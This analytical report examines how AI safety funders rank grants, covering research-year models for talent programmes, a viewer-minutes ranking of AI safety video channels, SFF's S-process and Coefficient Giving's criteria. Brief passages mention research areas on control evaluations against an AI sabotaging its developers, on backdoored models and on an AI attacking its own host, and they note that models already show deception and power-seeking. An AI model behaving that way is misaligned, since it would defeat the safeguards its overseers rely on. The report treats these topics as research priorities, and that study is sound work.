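The modellers concede that QARYs give no weight to work by politicians, lobbyists or military leaders. A fellowship that places people in government would therefore score zero unless its alumni also did research. The modellers suggest setting an exchange rate between QARYs and other goods, but they don't propose one. *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised for researchers* (2025) argues that research is not the field's most neglected talent and that the emphasis on it leaves too few people to run organisations or do advocacy, which some critics think funders also undervalue. If the paper is right, the model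 leaves out some of the work the field needs most.

Atlas has one known benefit of this kind. A man who taught there met a colleague who later brought him into 80,000 Hours' video work. The model would not count this benefit, both because he wasn't a participant and because he didn't become a researcher.

### The research discount rate

The model discounts the value of research by 20 per cent for each year it is delayed. A year of research done eight years from now, roughly when an undergraduate entering the third year would finish a doctorate, is therefore worth 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, of a year done today.

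Someone who prefers later research by 20 per cent a year would multiply by 1.2 instead. For that person, 0.23 of a research year eight years from now is worth as much as a full year today. The two people's valuations of the future graduate's work differ by a factor of 26, even if they agree about the graduate's ability and topic.

Discounting also lowers the scores of programmes for professionals, because their benefits are spread over a career. In the 100-scientist example, a 20 per cent discount reduces 60 years of research to the equivalent of 4.5, so the result falls from 600 to 45 QARYs per $1 million. In the final stage of the table for the real programmes, the scores of the professional programmes fall about 14-fold, the student group's about 20-fold, and those of MLSS and the stipends about 50-fold. Atlas's score falls the most, about 70-fold, because its participants are the youngest.

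Discounting changes the order. Before it is applied, the stipends score more than three times as high as the trojan prize, and afterwards they score slightly below it. At the default rate, all three professional programmes therefore rank above all four student programmes. Lower discount rates favour the student programmes, and at very low rates the stipends rank first overall. That probably requires valuing later research more than earlier research, since the workshop and the social score well above the stipends before discounting.

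The student group ranks first among the student programmes at very high discount rates and joint last at very low ones. It includes PhD students, who start producing research sooner. The three professional programmes keep the same order at every rate the modellers tried, because they all aim to change research straight away.

The modellers base the 20 per cent on how research fields grow. A new subfield often grows exponentially, and one more person matters far more among 3 researchers than among 300. They guess that interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, would now have 20 per cent more researchers if it had begun a year earlier. They also consider 30 per cent plausible, which would raise the 6 years to 17.

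People who favour later work can answer that the most useful safety research may need more advanced models and better concepts. The modellers reply that existing language models already show forms of deception and power-seeking, and that tests and benchmarks should carry over to new kinds of system. But even if today's research carries over, that doesn't establish a rate of 20 per cent. The argument from growth also weakens as a subfield matures, so a donor in 2026 might use a lower rate for interpretability than for a subject with three researchers. A donor who expects dangerous AI soon might use a higher rate.

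### Where the inputs came from

The student write-up describes its assumptions as "first-pass guesses", most of them made second-hand after "a short moment of thought". The modellers asked people who knew the programmes what participants worked on before and after attending, combined the answers with the Center's judgement of each topic's relevance, then adjusted the numbers to make them consistent.

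The social's score drew the most detailed criticism on the Effective Altruism Forum. A reader who went through the code found that it assumed the event would raise the relevance of attendees' research from 0.206 to 0.257, an increase of a quarter. After discounting, this comes to about half a QARY per attendee, and anyone who stayed longer than five minutes counted as an attendee. The reader also noticed that the code spread the total effect over 400 people, while the simulated attendance averaged about 312.

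Another commenter asked how the practitioners could know how many people had changed topic. The modellers agreed that the method was far from perfect and said they would rather survey participants before and after. They defended the ranking by arguing that the estimated effects on relevance differed only about twofold between programmes, while costs per participant differed about 20-fold and average job weights about sevenfold. The critic wasn't persuaded that the effects were so similar, and that claim does rest on the same practitioners' estimates. If the social changed people's research only a tenth as much as the modellers assumed, it would score 2,900 and fall behind the workshop.

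Readers were also puzzled by the modellers' two baselines. In one, a funder pays $500,000 for a scientist to research trojans for a year, producing an estimated 84 QARYs. In the other, $250,000 supports a PhD student for five years, producing an estimated 8.7. The modellers explained that they assume both people are 10 times as able as the average researcher and work on a topic 10 times as relevant as robustness. The scientist's year is therefore worth 100 QARYs, which falls to 84 after small reductions for time and productivity. The PhD student's total is much lower mainly because PhD students have a job weight of 0.1.

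The baseline scientist scores 170 per $1 million largely because of an assumption that the scientist has ten times the average ability. With average ability, the score would be 17, about the same as MLSS, the summer course that the write-up says lags behind direct funding. One reader could not find this assumption in the published code, where every ability setting appeared to be 1.

People had trouble with the discount rate when they applied the model to another programme. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* (2024) estimated that 5 to 10 per cent of that programme's participants become new safety researchers because of it. In a forum exchange, the assessor took a cost of $30,000 per new researcher, assumed ten QARYs from each, and got 333 QARYs per $1 million. Another commenter pointed out that at a 20 per cent discount rate, even an endless career adds up to only five discounted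 years. The assessor then counted ten years of work as 4.5, assumed that only half of the new researchers became scientists, and got about 75 QARYs per $1 million. A three-year delay before they started would roughly halve that figure.

### What programmes have measured since

In 2023 the modellers recommended comparing participants' research records, before and after a programme, with those of a control group. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, audited 17 programmes and found that none had published any comparison group. Two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims, and one gave a full cost per outcome. None had announced its measures of success before a cohort began. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, estimates total spending on such programmes at $70 million or more.

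The programmes mostly publish data on where their alumni work. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* examines more than 600 current and former fellows from nine advanced fellowships and provisionally finds that about 80 per cent of the alumni still work in AI safety. More than 10 per cent went on to another fellowship. Programmes that choose people already heading for the field can be expected to have high placement rates, so these rates don't establish how many careers a fellowship changed.

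MATS, one of the training programmes that Coefficient funds, surveyed its alumni, and 78 per cent of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. Combining the two answers overstates the result. Thomas-Walters also points out that 30 per cent of alumni would have taken part without a stipend, and suspects that people this motivated might have entered the field anyway. MATS warns that another of its surveys, which had 123 respondents in 2025, over-represents engaged and successful alumni. In September 2026 it advertised for someone to estimate the value of the marginal fellow and mentor. In the advertisement, *Impact Analyst* (2026), it conceded that its view of its own impact was "more qualitative than it should be".

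Coefficient has instead asked people in the field how they got there. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by Asya, reports on a 2023 survey of 329 people who were doing, or seemed likely to do, valuable work on global catastrophic risks. When asked for their four main influences, 25 per cent named a university group and 2 per cent named Atlas. This fits the model's preference for student groups only weakly, because there were many university groups, some of them years older than Atlas, and the survey did not cover costs. It also left out people who attended the same programmes and then did something else.

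Asya works on the Coefficient team that funds these programmes. The team gave away more than $150 million in 2025. The post argues that many people now joining research and policy organisations would do more good by building the field, because persuading one equally talented friend to join nearly doubles a person's lifetime impact. Asya has no rigorous method for comparing the two kinds of work, and says recruitment can do harm by misrepresenting ideas or giving influence to the wrong people.

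Thomas-Walters proposes comparing narrowly accepted applicants with narrowly rejected ones, a comparison Sempere thought possible but unlikely. Programmes already hold the application scores, and they could check eighteen months later who works full-time on AI safety. The scores are too imprecise for small differences to mean much. When one senior researcher re-rated 60 junior researchers on a ten-point scale, the average change was close to zero but the standard deviation was 1.37 points. Most cohorts are small, so programmes would probably have to pool their data.

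Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, opposed a different suggestion, that MATS assign some places at random. He argued that the field had too few years left to risk weaker cohorts, and he thinks mentors, who volunteer their time and choose their own fellows, would object. Thomas-Walters replied that her design involves no randomisation and would not change who gets in. Kidd's view that little time is left would also justify a research discount rate well above 20 per cent, which would count against programmes whose students need years of further training.

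Someone from ML4Good, which runs AI safety training camps, objected that a comparison of people near the cut-off would leave out the best participants, and that the top three in a group of fifteen may achieve more than the other twelve combined. Thomas-Walters answered that the best applicants are also the most likely to find safety work without help. No one has tested either claim, but a funder deciding whether to pay for ten more places needs to know about the people near the cut-off. ML4Good published its own impact assessment after reading the audit and plans to include a comparison group for its next cohort.

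Even a good comparison of applicants would not account for the other candidates they compete with for jobs. If an alumnus takes a post that another candidate would have filled equally well, the field may gain nothing, but the QARY model still counts the alumnus's full contribution. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate that research programmes will produce 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026, while the field is short of mentors, managers and grantmakers. She suggests asking employers whom they would have hired otherwise. If half of a programme's alumni displaced equally good candidates who then left the field, the programme's benefit would be about half the model's estimate.

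## A 2025 ranking of AI safety video channels

In early September 2025, the video maker Michaël Trazzi (2025) asked in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* whether anyone published cost-effectiveness estimates for AI safety charities. The answer was more or less no, apart from some models Sempere had made in 2021. Austin Chen of Manifund, a site where donors fund projects, suggested that one reason was that results in this field take years to appear, and another was that publishing criticism of people in a small community takes a thick skin.

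A week later, Marcus Abramovitch and his colleague Austin Chen (2025) tried it themselves in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*. They ranked video channels by the attention they get per dollar and called the result *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*. They chose video because views are public and creators can say what they spent. Both had an interest in the results. Abramovitch allocates grants through Manifund, and Chen notes in the version in Manifund's newsletter that AI safety videos were among Manifund's most popular projects.

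### The formula

**quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar = (views × length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm) ÷ cost**

The first three terms give viewer-minutes, the total time people spent watching. Qa is the quality of the audience. Qf is the fidelity of the message, or how well the video conveys something important. Qm is the alignment of the message, or how close it is to the one the evaluator most wants to spread. Like the QARY, the result is a proxy for risk reduction.

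A commenter on the forum post worked out the unadjusted figure for *Writing Doom*, Suzy Shepherd's 27-minute film about superintelligence. It had 507,000 views. If the average viewer watched a third of it, that makes

507,000 × 27 × 1/3 = 4,563,000 viewer-minutes

and at $20,000 the film produced about 228 viewer-minutes per dollar. But the $20,000 was a prize the film had won, and the commenter didn't know whether it covered Shepherd's costs and time. If the true cost was $10,000, the figure is 456, and if it was $40,000, the figure is 114. The quality factors then multiply whatever comes out. With an audience factor of 4, a fidelity of 0.5 and an alignment of 1, all invented here, 228 becomes 456.

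### Minutes and costs

Abramovitch wrote a script to collect the views and length of every video on a channel, and assumed that viewers watched 33 per cent of each. When creators sent him their own data, he used that instead. The assumption looks reasonable for long, polished videos, since 80,000 Hours (2025) later reported 29 and 35 per cent for two of its own. Trazzi's most-viewed podcasts average 12 per cent, so the script could overstate podcast viewing almost threefold.

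Costs include the creator's unpaid work, valued at their market rate. Otherwise, a creator could rise in the ranking by not taking a salary. Abramovitch and Chen also subtract advertising and sponsorship income. This triples the score of *Cognitive Revolution*, a podcast that sells sponsorships, because subtracting its estimated $500,000 in revenue reduces its cost from $750,000 to $250,000. Another $250,000 of revenue would have made its cost zero and its score infinite. They acknowledged that the podcast "somewhat breaks" their formulas.

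In the forum discussion, Michael Dickens, who writes about where to donate, recalculated the ranking by views per dollar. The figures in the minutes column below are approximate because they were back-calculated from his lists.

| Channel | Views per dollar | Viewer-minutes per dollar, before quality factors |
|---|---|---|
| AI in Context (80,000 Hours) | 36 | 350 |
| AI Species | 35 | 340 |
| Cognitive Revolution | 23 | 240 |
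| Future of Life Institute podcast | 35 | 170 |
| The AI Risk Network | 8 | 140 |
| The Inside View (Trazzi, YouTube) | 7 | 55 |
| Robert Miles AI Safety | 7 | 32 |
| Rational Animations | 5 | 28 |
| Doom Debates | 1 | 20 |
| Trazzi's TikTok clips | 217 | 18 |

Several of these figures were disputed or found to be wrong within days. The TikTok figure was too low by a factor of about nine. Trazzi had sent only view counts, so Abramovitch had estimated the watch times. The correct total was 4.15 million minutes, or 160 minutes per dollar at Abramovitch's cost of $26,000, which moves the clips from the bottom of the ranking to the middle. Trazzi preferred a cost of $8,000, for the four weeks he had worked on his grant. Abramovitch counted all thirteen weeks of posting, at the $2,000 a week Trazzi had asked for. Abramovitch's rule is better for comparing resources used, and he applied it to other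 creators too.

Abramovitch had compared the Future of Life Institute's 17 million views across its whole channel with $500,000, which Trazzi took to be the budget of its podcast. The podcast had about 1 million views. Counting only those lowers the institute's views per dollar from about 35 to 2. Abramovitch agreed that this estimate was very uncertain and was waiting for the institute's data.

The cost of an established channel is hard to estimate, as the case of Robert Miles shows. Many people in the field regard him as the original AI safety YouTuber. The ranking put his costs at $100,000 a year for ten years and his audience at 31.6 million viewer-minutes. Miles replied that his grants came to only about $300,000, that his channel had 46.4 million minutes, and that his appearances on another channel, Computerphile, added an estimated 97 million. Counting everything he listed gives 479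 minutes per dollar. Chen explained that the $1 million was meant to include unpaid time, and at that cost Miles's own channel gives 46. His score therefore depends on whether unpaid time counts as a cost and whether he gets credit for the Computerphile audience.

Trazzi complained that he had offered to help if Chen and Abramovitch delayed publication. Chen replied that waiting for everyone would have delayed the work too long, since the two of them together could give it only about a quarter of a full-time worker's hours. They preferred to publish and take corrections in public.

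### Who set the quality factors

Abramovitch set the weights after watching a lot of the videos and discussing them with Chen, who said he had no strong views on the weights. An audience factor of 1 means the audience is equivalent to a random sample of humanity. Abramovitch gave Trazzi's TikTok viewers 2, Rational Animations 4, the technical podcasts about 6 and Miles 12.

Abramovitch based the 12 on an informal survey. Over three days he asked about 50 people which AI safety creators they watched or liked best. All of them named Miles first, and three said they worked in AI safety because of him. About 46 of the 50 were people he met at Mox, a San Francisco workspace, or at a social event. Trazzi objected that Miles comes to mind first because he was the earliest AI safety YouTuber and shows his face on screen. Abramovitch thought 12 was, if anything, too low, because Miles draws young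 people who like technical problems. The survey shows that Miles is well known among people close to the field, but nobody sampled the viewers of his channel or Rational Animations, so it can't establish that his average viewer is three times as valuable as theirs.

Abramovitch and Chen considered using income as a rough measure of audience quality, which would count an average American as about seven average people. They thought this might be too controversial. It would also have missed what they cared about, since they would rather reach a poor computer science student at MIT than a property developer in Miami.

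Fidelity is measured against the average Miles video, which scores 1. No other channel scored above about 0.5, and the TikTok clips got 0.1 because Abramovitch thought short podcast excerpts conveyed little. A reader of the newsletter version proposed Anthropic's videos as a more typical reference, which would multiply every channel's fidelity by the same number and leave the order unchanged.

The factors multiply to 12 for Miles, 0.2 for The Inside View and 0.1 for the TikTok clips. This raises Miles from 32 to about 380 per dollar and lowers The Inside View from 55 to 11. Trazzi pointed out that one of his most popular videos is an interview with Miles, which makes a sixtyfold gap in quality hard to defend. His own estimate for The Inside View was 6 × 0.45 × 1 = 2.7, which would raise its figure from 55 to about 150. He first gave his TikTok clips a fidelity of 0.9, then halved it after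 Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, doubted that anything on TikTok could score so high. With the corrected watch time, the clips get 16 per dollar on Abramovitch's weights and 160 on Trazzi's.

Abramovitch had previously criticised Trazzi's project on Manifund as an example of wasteful spending. He said that this hadn't influenced the weights and that he had planned the ranking before Trazzi asked for money.

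Rational Animations ranked eighth with or without the adjustments, mainly because it had spent about $4.4 million, more than all the other channels combined. According to Abramovitch and Chen, AI Species and Cognitive Revolution had the best adjusted results, and good channels produce roughly 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar, although the figure for Miles is above that range. By comparison, they estimated that paying people the average world wage to watch would buy 10 minutes per dollar, and promoting existing videos on YouTube about 8.

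Alignment of message, which runs from −1 to 1, is the most subjective factor, as they acknowledge. In their example, an evaluator who most wants viewers to take up AI safety careers gives that message a 1 and a video calling for a pause in AI development a 0.5. Someone who prefers a pause might reverse the two numbers. If the two videos are otherwise equal, the first evaluator scores the careers video twice as high as the pause video, and the second scores it half as high. A third evaluator who thinks a pause would do harm gives the pause video a negative number, so each extra viewer lowers its score.

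The factor therefore gives higher scores to channels that agree with whoever fills it in. Abramovitch replied that people should copy the spreadsheet and enter their own values. That works for donors who have a view on pausing AI and make the changes, but those who read only the published ranking get one based on Abramovitch's view of the message as well as the cost data.

### Long views and short ones

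The formula treats a 60-minute view as equal to thirty 2-minute views. Dickens suspected that the hundredth minute a person watches matters far less than the first. The TikTok clips rank first on views per dollar, with six times as many as any other channel.

In the discussion, another commenter preferred 100 million people watching two minutes to 4 million watching an hour. Abramovitch thought he might agree, but he was fairly sure he would take 5 or 6 million hour-long views over the 100 million short ones. Under his formula, 3.3 million hour-long views equal the 100 million short ones. His preferences suggest that the formula overvalues hour-long views by roughly 20 to 80 per cent, which fits his description of the relationship as slightly less than proportional. An error of that size would barely change the ranking, because the gaps in the table are mostly larger.

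Drew Spartz, who runs AI Species, cited advertising rates as evidence. He said sponsors and advertisers pay 10 to 100 times less for a view of a short clip because its makers have little influence over what their viewers do next. His own 40-minute video earned about $7 per thousand views, less than twice the $4 or so his 10-minute video earned, though he attributed the difference to the number of advertisements YouTube shows. Advertisers also want sales, but a clip that sells nothing might still introduce millions of people to the idea that AI is dangerous. One commenter argued that short clips do most of their good by prompting the platform to show people more videos on the subject.

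### Attention or action

Abramovitch said he wanted to buy thought, career changes, protests and letters to governments. He used minutes as his measure because he believed people rarely act on a one-minute video. Trazzi replied in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (2025) that the ranking should in that case count actions directly, and that Siliconversations, a channel missing from the original list, would then rank first.

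In May 2025 Siliconversations released a video made solely to get viewers to email their representatives about AI, using a tool from the campaign group ControlAI. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one email for every 40 views. A video that Rational Animations made with ControlAI got 1.4 million views, but Trazzi believes, from talking to both organisations, that it produced far fewer emails.

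He proposes replacing minutes with this:

**quality-adjusted views = views × Qa × Qf × Qm × successful actions per view × Qn × Qo**

Qn is higher for neglected kinds of video, and Qo is higher for original ideas. Views multiplied by actions per view equals the number of actions, so the Siliconversations video starts with 2,000 and the other factors adjust that number. A video with no call to action scores zero, however many people it introduces to the subject. Trazzi recognises this problem, since a career change may take years and many videos. He would rather compare channels that do the same job, such as podcasts with podcasts, and look for the step where the field loses the most potential recruits. Counting actions also requires weighting the value of an email against that of a new researcher. The formula leaves out cost, which a donor would have to add back.

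A ranking could also measure whether people change their minds, which comes between watching and acting. Martin Percy, who makes interactive films, thought the post should have claimed only to measure cost per view, since YouTube doesn't record what anyone learned. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, which places articles about AI risk in the press, described surveys of people before and after they saw its material. On average, the material persuaded 22 per cent of them that AI is an existential risk, and they stayed persuaded. A survey like that would let a funder compare a clip with a podcast without first deciding how much a minute of each is worth.

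### What followed

In December 2025, 80,000 Hours published results for the first two long videos on its channel AI in Context. The first, about the forecast *AI 2027*, was the one included in the ranking. It cost about $160,000 including staff time and had been watched for 1.4 million hours, or 11 cents an hour. The second, about an episode in which xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", cost $174,000, or 39 cents an hour. In the ranking's units, the first video got about 545 minutes per dollar and the second 154. The first had been out three months longer, but views of both had tailed off by then. AI in Context had ranked near the top because of one exceptional video, and its next was less than a third as cost-effective.

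80,000 Hours guesses that an hour of watching is worth between 1/300 and 1/3 of an hour spent reading its website. By that estimate, the first video cost between 33 cents and $33 for the equivalent of each reading hour. 80,000 Hours says even $33 is cheap compared with its other programmes. When a reader asked what the videos were meant to achieve, the team said it had no final measure yet and didn't know how much impact it was having.

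Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* uses the ranking to raise interest in training new creators, promising about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar. Abramovitch and Chen had warned that their figures were averages, not marginal returns. The average also comes from channels that survived. Some of the beginners a fellowship pays for will never find an audience, and the calculation should include the money spent on them.

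Chen co-founded a similar programme, the Frame Fellowship, which took 11 creators from more than 150 applicants for its first cohort in early 2026, according to *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*. A proposal on Manifund calls for eight watch parties to test how well YouTube's engagement figures track what viewers understand. Abramovitch had planned to extend the ranking to books, policy work and research. When asked in April 2026 what else Manifund had published, Chen pointed to the video ranking and said nothing more was coming.

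## Rankings from evaluators' judgement: two funders and an expert panel

Most AI safety funding is granted without a formula like the ones for research years and viewer-minutes. Funders ask people they trust what a grant would be worth, and fund the proposals those people rate highest. This still produces a ranking, and a few funders have tried to make it more systematic.

The most mathematical attempt is the S-process (S for "simulation") of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn on his giving. Evaluators, called recommenders, draw a curve for each applicant showing how valuable another dollar would be at each level of funding. An algorithm then calculates the grants from these curves.

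### How the S-process works

A round goes roughly like this:

1. Organisations apply. The Survival and Flourishing Fund guarantees consideration only to applicants who first win a speculation grant, a quick payment from someone with a budget to spend on their own judgement. Recommenders can admit others.
2. Each recommender studies the applications and draws curves for the ones they evaluate.
3. The recommenders discuss their evaluations, voting on which topics to take first, and redraw their curves, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund explains.
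4. Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much he values letting each of them direct another dollar.
5. The algorithm has the recommenders take turns. At each turn, some of a recommender's money goes to the applicant whose next dollar is worth most on that recommender's curves, given what everyone has contributed so far.
6. Tallinn looks at the result and can change it.

Suppose an evaluator has $100,000 to divide between two organisations, X and Y. She values the first dollar to X at 10 and the first dollar to Y at 6, and each value falls in a straight line to 0 at $200,000. She gives only to X until it has $80,000, because at that point its next dollar is also worth 6. She then divides the last $20,000 so that the two marginal values stay equal. X ends up with $87,500 and Y with $12,500:

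10 × (1 − 87,500/200,000) = 6 × (1 − 12,500/200,000) = 5.625

A second evaluator also has $100,000. He agrees with her about Y, sees no value in X, and values the first dollar to a third organisation, Z, at 10. She sees no value in Z. The table compares the S-process with a simpler method that averages their curves and uses the result to allocate the $200,000.

| Method | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
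| S-process | $90,909 | $18,182 | $90,909 |
| Averaged curves | $58,824 | $82,353 | $58,824 |

Y, the only organisation both evaluators like, gets the most money from averaging and the least from the S-process. The Survival and Flourishing Fund intends this result. According to its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), the system generally favours grants that at least one recommender is excited about over grants that everyone is excited about. That year the fund also added an artificial recommender that averaged everyone's curves, but this recommender directed only $1.69 million of the $19 million recommended.

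If the second evaluator multiplied all his curves by ten, the grants would stay the same, because he would still have the same budget and the same order of preference. So the evaluators don't have to agree on a unit such as the microdoom. The drawback is that the final grants don't show how much good anyone expects a dollar to do.

Evaluators can also gain by lying. If the first evaluator pretends to see no value in Y, she puts her whole $100,000 into X and only the second evaluator funds Y. Y gets $12,500, and judged by her real curves, this outcome is worth 2 per cent more to the first evaluator than the honest one. If both pretend, Y gets nothing and each is 7 per cent worse off than if both had been honest. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and has been a recommender four times, concedes in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that people can game the system somewhat, but thinks they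 can't do it without being obvious. He says the fund is unusually good at shutting out people who try.

### Enthusiasm and time pressure

The 2024 round had six recommenders on its main track and three each on its freedom and fairness tracks. Of the 80 organisations in the published results, 54 received money from only one track and three from all of them. MATS received $639,000, all from the main track.

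A zero from one track doesn't necessarily reflect a low opinion of the applicant, because a recommender may leave the applicant for others to fund. Mowshowitz (2025), who was on the freedom track that year, says in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he gave talent programmes low priority partly because he expected other people to fund them. That is sensible if he is right about the others, but if several recommenders make the same guess, a programme they all value can be underfunded.

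Favouring enthusiasm also brings back the optimizer's curse. If twelve people estimate the value of the same grant with independent and unbiased errors, the highest estimate will on average be about 1.6 standard errors too high. The S-process limits the damage because an over-excited recommender can spend only the money Tallinn entrusts to them, but the other recommenders can't stop them from spending it. In 2024 the Charter Cities Institute got $119,000, all from the freedom track, and the fund's results list two public disendorsements of the grant from recommenders.

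The 2026 round put more strain on the recommenders. They had over 200 applications even after a preliminary filter, and the fund asked each of them for about 30 hours of work, or about nine minutes per application if divided equally. Recommenders don't evaluate every application in depth, and Mowshowitz spent longer than 30 hours, sometimes several times longer. He still felt short of time and thought the process was "clearly breaking down". He had written a year earlier that substantial reliance on heuristics was inevitable.

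He also complained that a recommender has to compress many conflicting considerations into one marginal value per dollar, a problem that more hours would not fix. The height of a curve might reflect the chance of success, how much the topic matters and how likely another donor is to step in. The Center for AI Safety's model has separate numbers for a researcher's ability and the relevance of the topic, so a reader can dispute one and accept the other. A reader can't do this with a recommender's curve unless the recommender explains it in notes.

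Mowshowitz also warns donors against judging a charity only by what an extra dollar would achieve. Suppose a charity spends its secure income on its best programme and asks for money for a less important one. An extra dollar would look much more valuable if the charity had instead funded the lesser programme and left its best one unfunded. A funder who gives strictly by marginal value therefore rewards charities for putting their best work at risk. Mowshowitz thinks donors who insist on being the funder of last resort are failing to cooperate with everyone else.

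SFF settles part of the ranking before any recommender draws a curve, by holding separate rounds for some causes. *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* lists rounds for climate change, animal welfare, and human self-enhancement and empowerment. An animal charity in a themed round competes with other animal charities, so nobody in that round has to weigh the welfare of chickens against a small reduction in extinction risk. The fund expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million across all its 2026 rounds and tracks.

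### Lightcone Commons

In *Lightcone Commons*, Oliver Habryka (2026) announced a platform that opens the S-process to other donors. Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit that helped build the software. Anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year can join. They can fund projects directly or draw curves for evaluators and let the evaluators choose.

He expected the first round to move $15 million to $25 million. Tallinn offered $10 million if other donors put up as much, and Dustin Moskovitz offered about $5 million. The Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund planned to contribute about $2 million each. Applications closed in late August 2026, and recommendations were due about two months later. New rounds were to follow every three months.

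Funders who want the same project split its cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose one funder has $10 million and would give a project up to $100,000, while another has $5 million and would give it up to $150,000. They share the first $100,000, paying $66,667 and $33,333, and the second funder pays the remaining $50,000 alone. Splitting the cost should reduce the problem Sempere described, in which each funder holds back in the hope that the other will pay. Funders may still be tempted to understate how much they like a project, as the example with X and Y shows.

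The platform drops some of the fund's requirements. Evaluators needn't look at every application or attend meetings, and Mowshowitz plans to ignore anything outside his main interests. Nobody can veto a grant. Donors can give trusted people a budget for immediate grants. If the next round allocates money to a project that has already received such a grant, the first dollars go back to the person who made the grant, who can then spend them again. The system therefore rewards people for predicting what the evaluators will like.

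Evaluators earn 2 per cent of the money they direct, and the platform takes 3 per cent. An evaluator who directs $2 million earns $40,000, which pays for work that is often unpaid or rushed. But an evaluator's income depends on whether donors trust them now, while the results of the grants may take years to appear.

### How Coefficient Giving chooses

At Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker investigates a proposal and, instead of drawing a curve, writes a recommendation for senior staff, who decide whether to approve the grant. Hazell says a grant that looks obviously good to a specialist may not look that way to a chief executive with little time, so part of the grantmaker's job is to argue for it internally. A grant's chances therefore depend partly on how persuasive the grantmaker is.

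For AI governance, Coefficient's published criteria include:

- the applicant's theory of change (how the work is supposed to lead to the result)
- track record
- strategic judgement
- awareness of risks
- cost-effectiveness

Grantmakers weigh these together and don't publish a separate score for each. They can also change a proposal before judging it, for instance by asking for a bigger budget for one part or making the second half of the money depend on progress.

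The largest division of money happens before anyone compares AI grants. In 2016 Karnofsky set out a policy he called worldview diversification. The funder would put substantial sums behind several ethical outlooks, such as concern for people alive today, for animals and for future generations, even if one of them had far more expected value than the rest. In the toy ranking of a research grant against pathogen screening, the funder would set up one budget with *w* at 0 and another with *w* at 1. It would spend each budget on the option that ranks higher at that value of *w*, and would never have to decide which option ranks higher overall.

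Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) groups its AI grants under three aims: making AI's abilities and dangers more visible, developing safeguards, and building up people and institutions. In the article's one explicit comparison, Coefficient says it can typically point outside donors to opportunities 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as the marginal AI safety grant from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. The article, which is an appeal for donors, gives reasons for this range but no calculation.

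One reason is that Good Ventures declines some good opportunities, including some conservative groups working on AI policy. Another is that many grantees want no single funder to supply most of their money, so a dollar from someone else can unlock about a dollar from Good Ventures. This less than doubles the outside dollar's impact, because the unlocked dollar would otherwise have paid for something else. Suppose the grantee is *a* times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grant. The outside dollar does *a* units of good, and moving the Good Ventures dollar adds *a* − 1, for a total of 2*a* − 1. If *a* is 1, the match adds nothing. For matching alone to produce the claimed range of 2 to 5, the grantee would need to be between 1.5 and 3 times as cost-effective as the marginal grant.

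Much of the ranking takes place before there are any proposals. Jake Mendel, who works on Coefficient Giving's technical safety team, spends most of his time trying to get better proposals, by describing research he wants to fund or pitching ideas to researchers. Hazell reports that Coefficient recently paused its open call for AI governance proposals, partly to free staff for this kind of work. In *Project Tailwind* (2026), Coefficient looks for founders to take on problems that nobody has taken responsibility for. Because the funder chooses the problems before looking for people, an outsider with a different view of what matters may never see a call that fits.

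Open Philanthropy (2025), as Coefficient was then called, ranked the 21 research areas in its call for technical research by putting a star beside its favourites and a dagger beside those where proposals would face a high bar. Applicants choosing between several areas were to avoid those with a dagger and ideally pick one with a star.

Four of the starred areas were:

- finding inputs that make a model competently pursue goals its developer tried to rule out
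- control evaluations, which test whether safeguards would hold if the AI were trying to sabotage its developers
- backdoors, in which researchers build models that misbehave on certain inputs and see whether others can catch or fix them
- new ways to stop a model's worst behaviour, beyond training it on attacks

Making models forget dangerous knowledge had neither mark.

The descriptions of each area are detailed. They explain, for example, that a control evaluation needs realistic tasks, a team that designs the safeguards and a strong opposing team that plans the sabotage. The stars are much less informative. The Center for AI Safety's model at least gave each topic a number, whereas a star might stand for a preference of 10 per cent or a factor of 100, so an applicant with a good idea in an unstarred area can't tell whether switching is worth it.

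### An expert panel on AI security

For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted a panel of more than 20 experts on protecting AI systems from theft and attack, and on protecting everyone else from attacks that use AI. Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, led the work with the research institute RAND.

Fourteen experts at a workshop rated the importance of projects from 1 to 5. Seven others estimated how much effort each would take, and two researchers counted the serious efforts already under way. They scored 68 projects in all, with this formula:

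**cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))**

"Cost" here means difficulty, such as the number of organisations that have to cooperate, and not money alone, so the result doesn't show how much good is done per dollar. A project that needs little coordination but a lot of expensive hardware could be rated low-cost.

| Rank | By importance | Score | By cost-effectiveness | Score |
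|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | National strategy to deter theft or sabotage of AI | 46.9 | Hub for security tools and guidance | 2.29 |
| 2 | Sharing government intelligence with AI labs | 46.8 | Auditing protocols for AI companies | 1.74 |
| 3 | Permission rules for AI agents | 46.0 | Specifications for simulated attacks | 1.27 |
| 4 | Hardware that protects AI systems while they run | 42.7 | Plans for responding to incidents | 1.00 |
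| 5 | AI that writes more secure code | 41.0 | Risk management for AI agents | 0.84 |
| 6 | Public-private investment in security | 38.5 | Studying how an AI might attack its own host | 0.65 |
| 7 | Sharing information across sectors | 37.9 | Rules for reporting incidents | 0.59 |
| 8 | Auditing protocols for AI companies | 36.8 | Technical security standards | 0.54 |
| 9 | Tamper-proof hardware for storing models | 35.5 | Linking AI capabilities to harm in society | 0.53 |
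| 10 | Provable limits on what an AI can do | 35.2 | Standard vocabulary | 0.51 |

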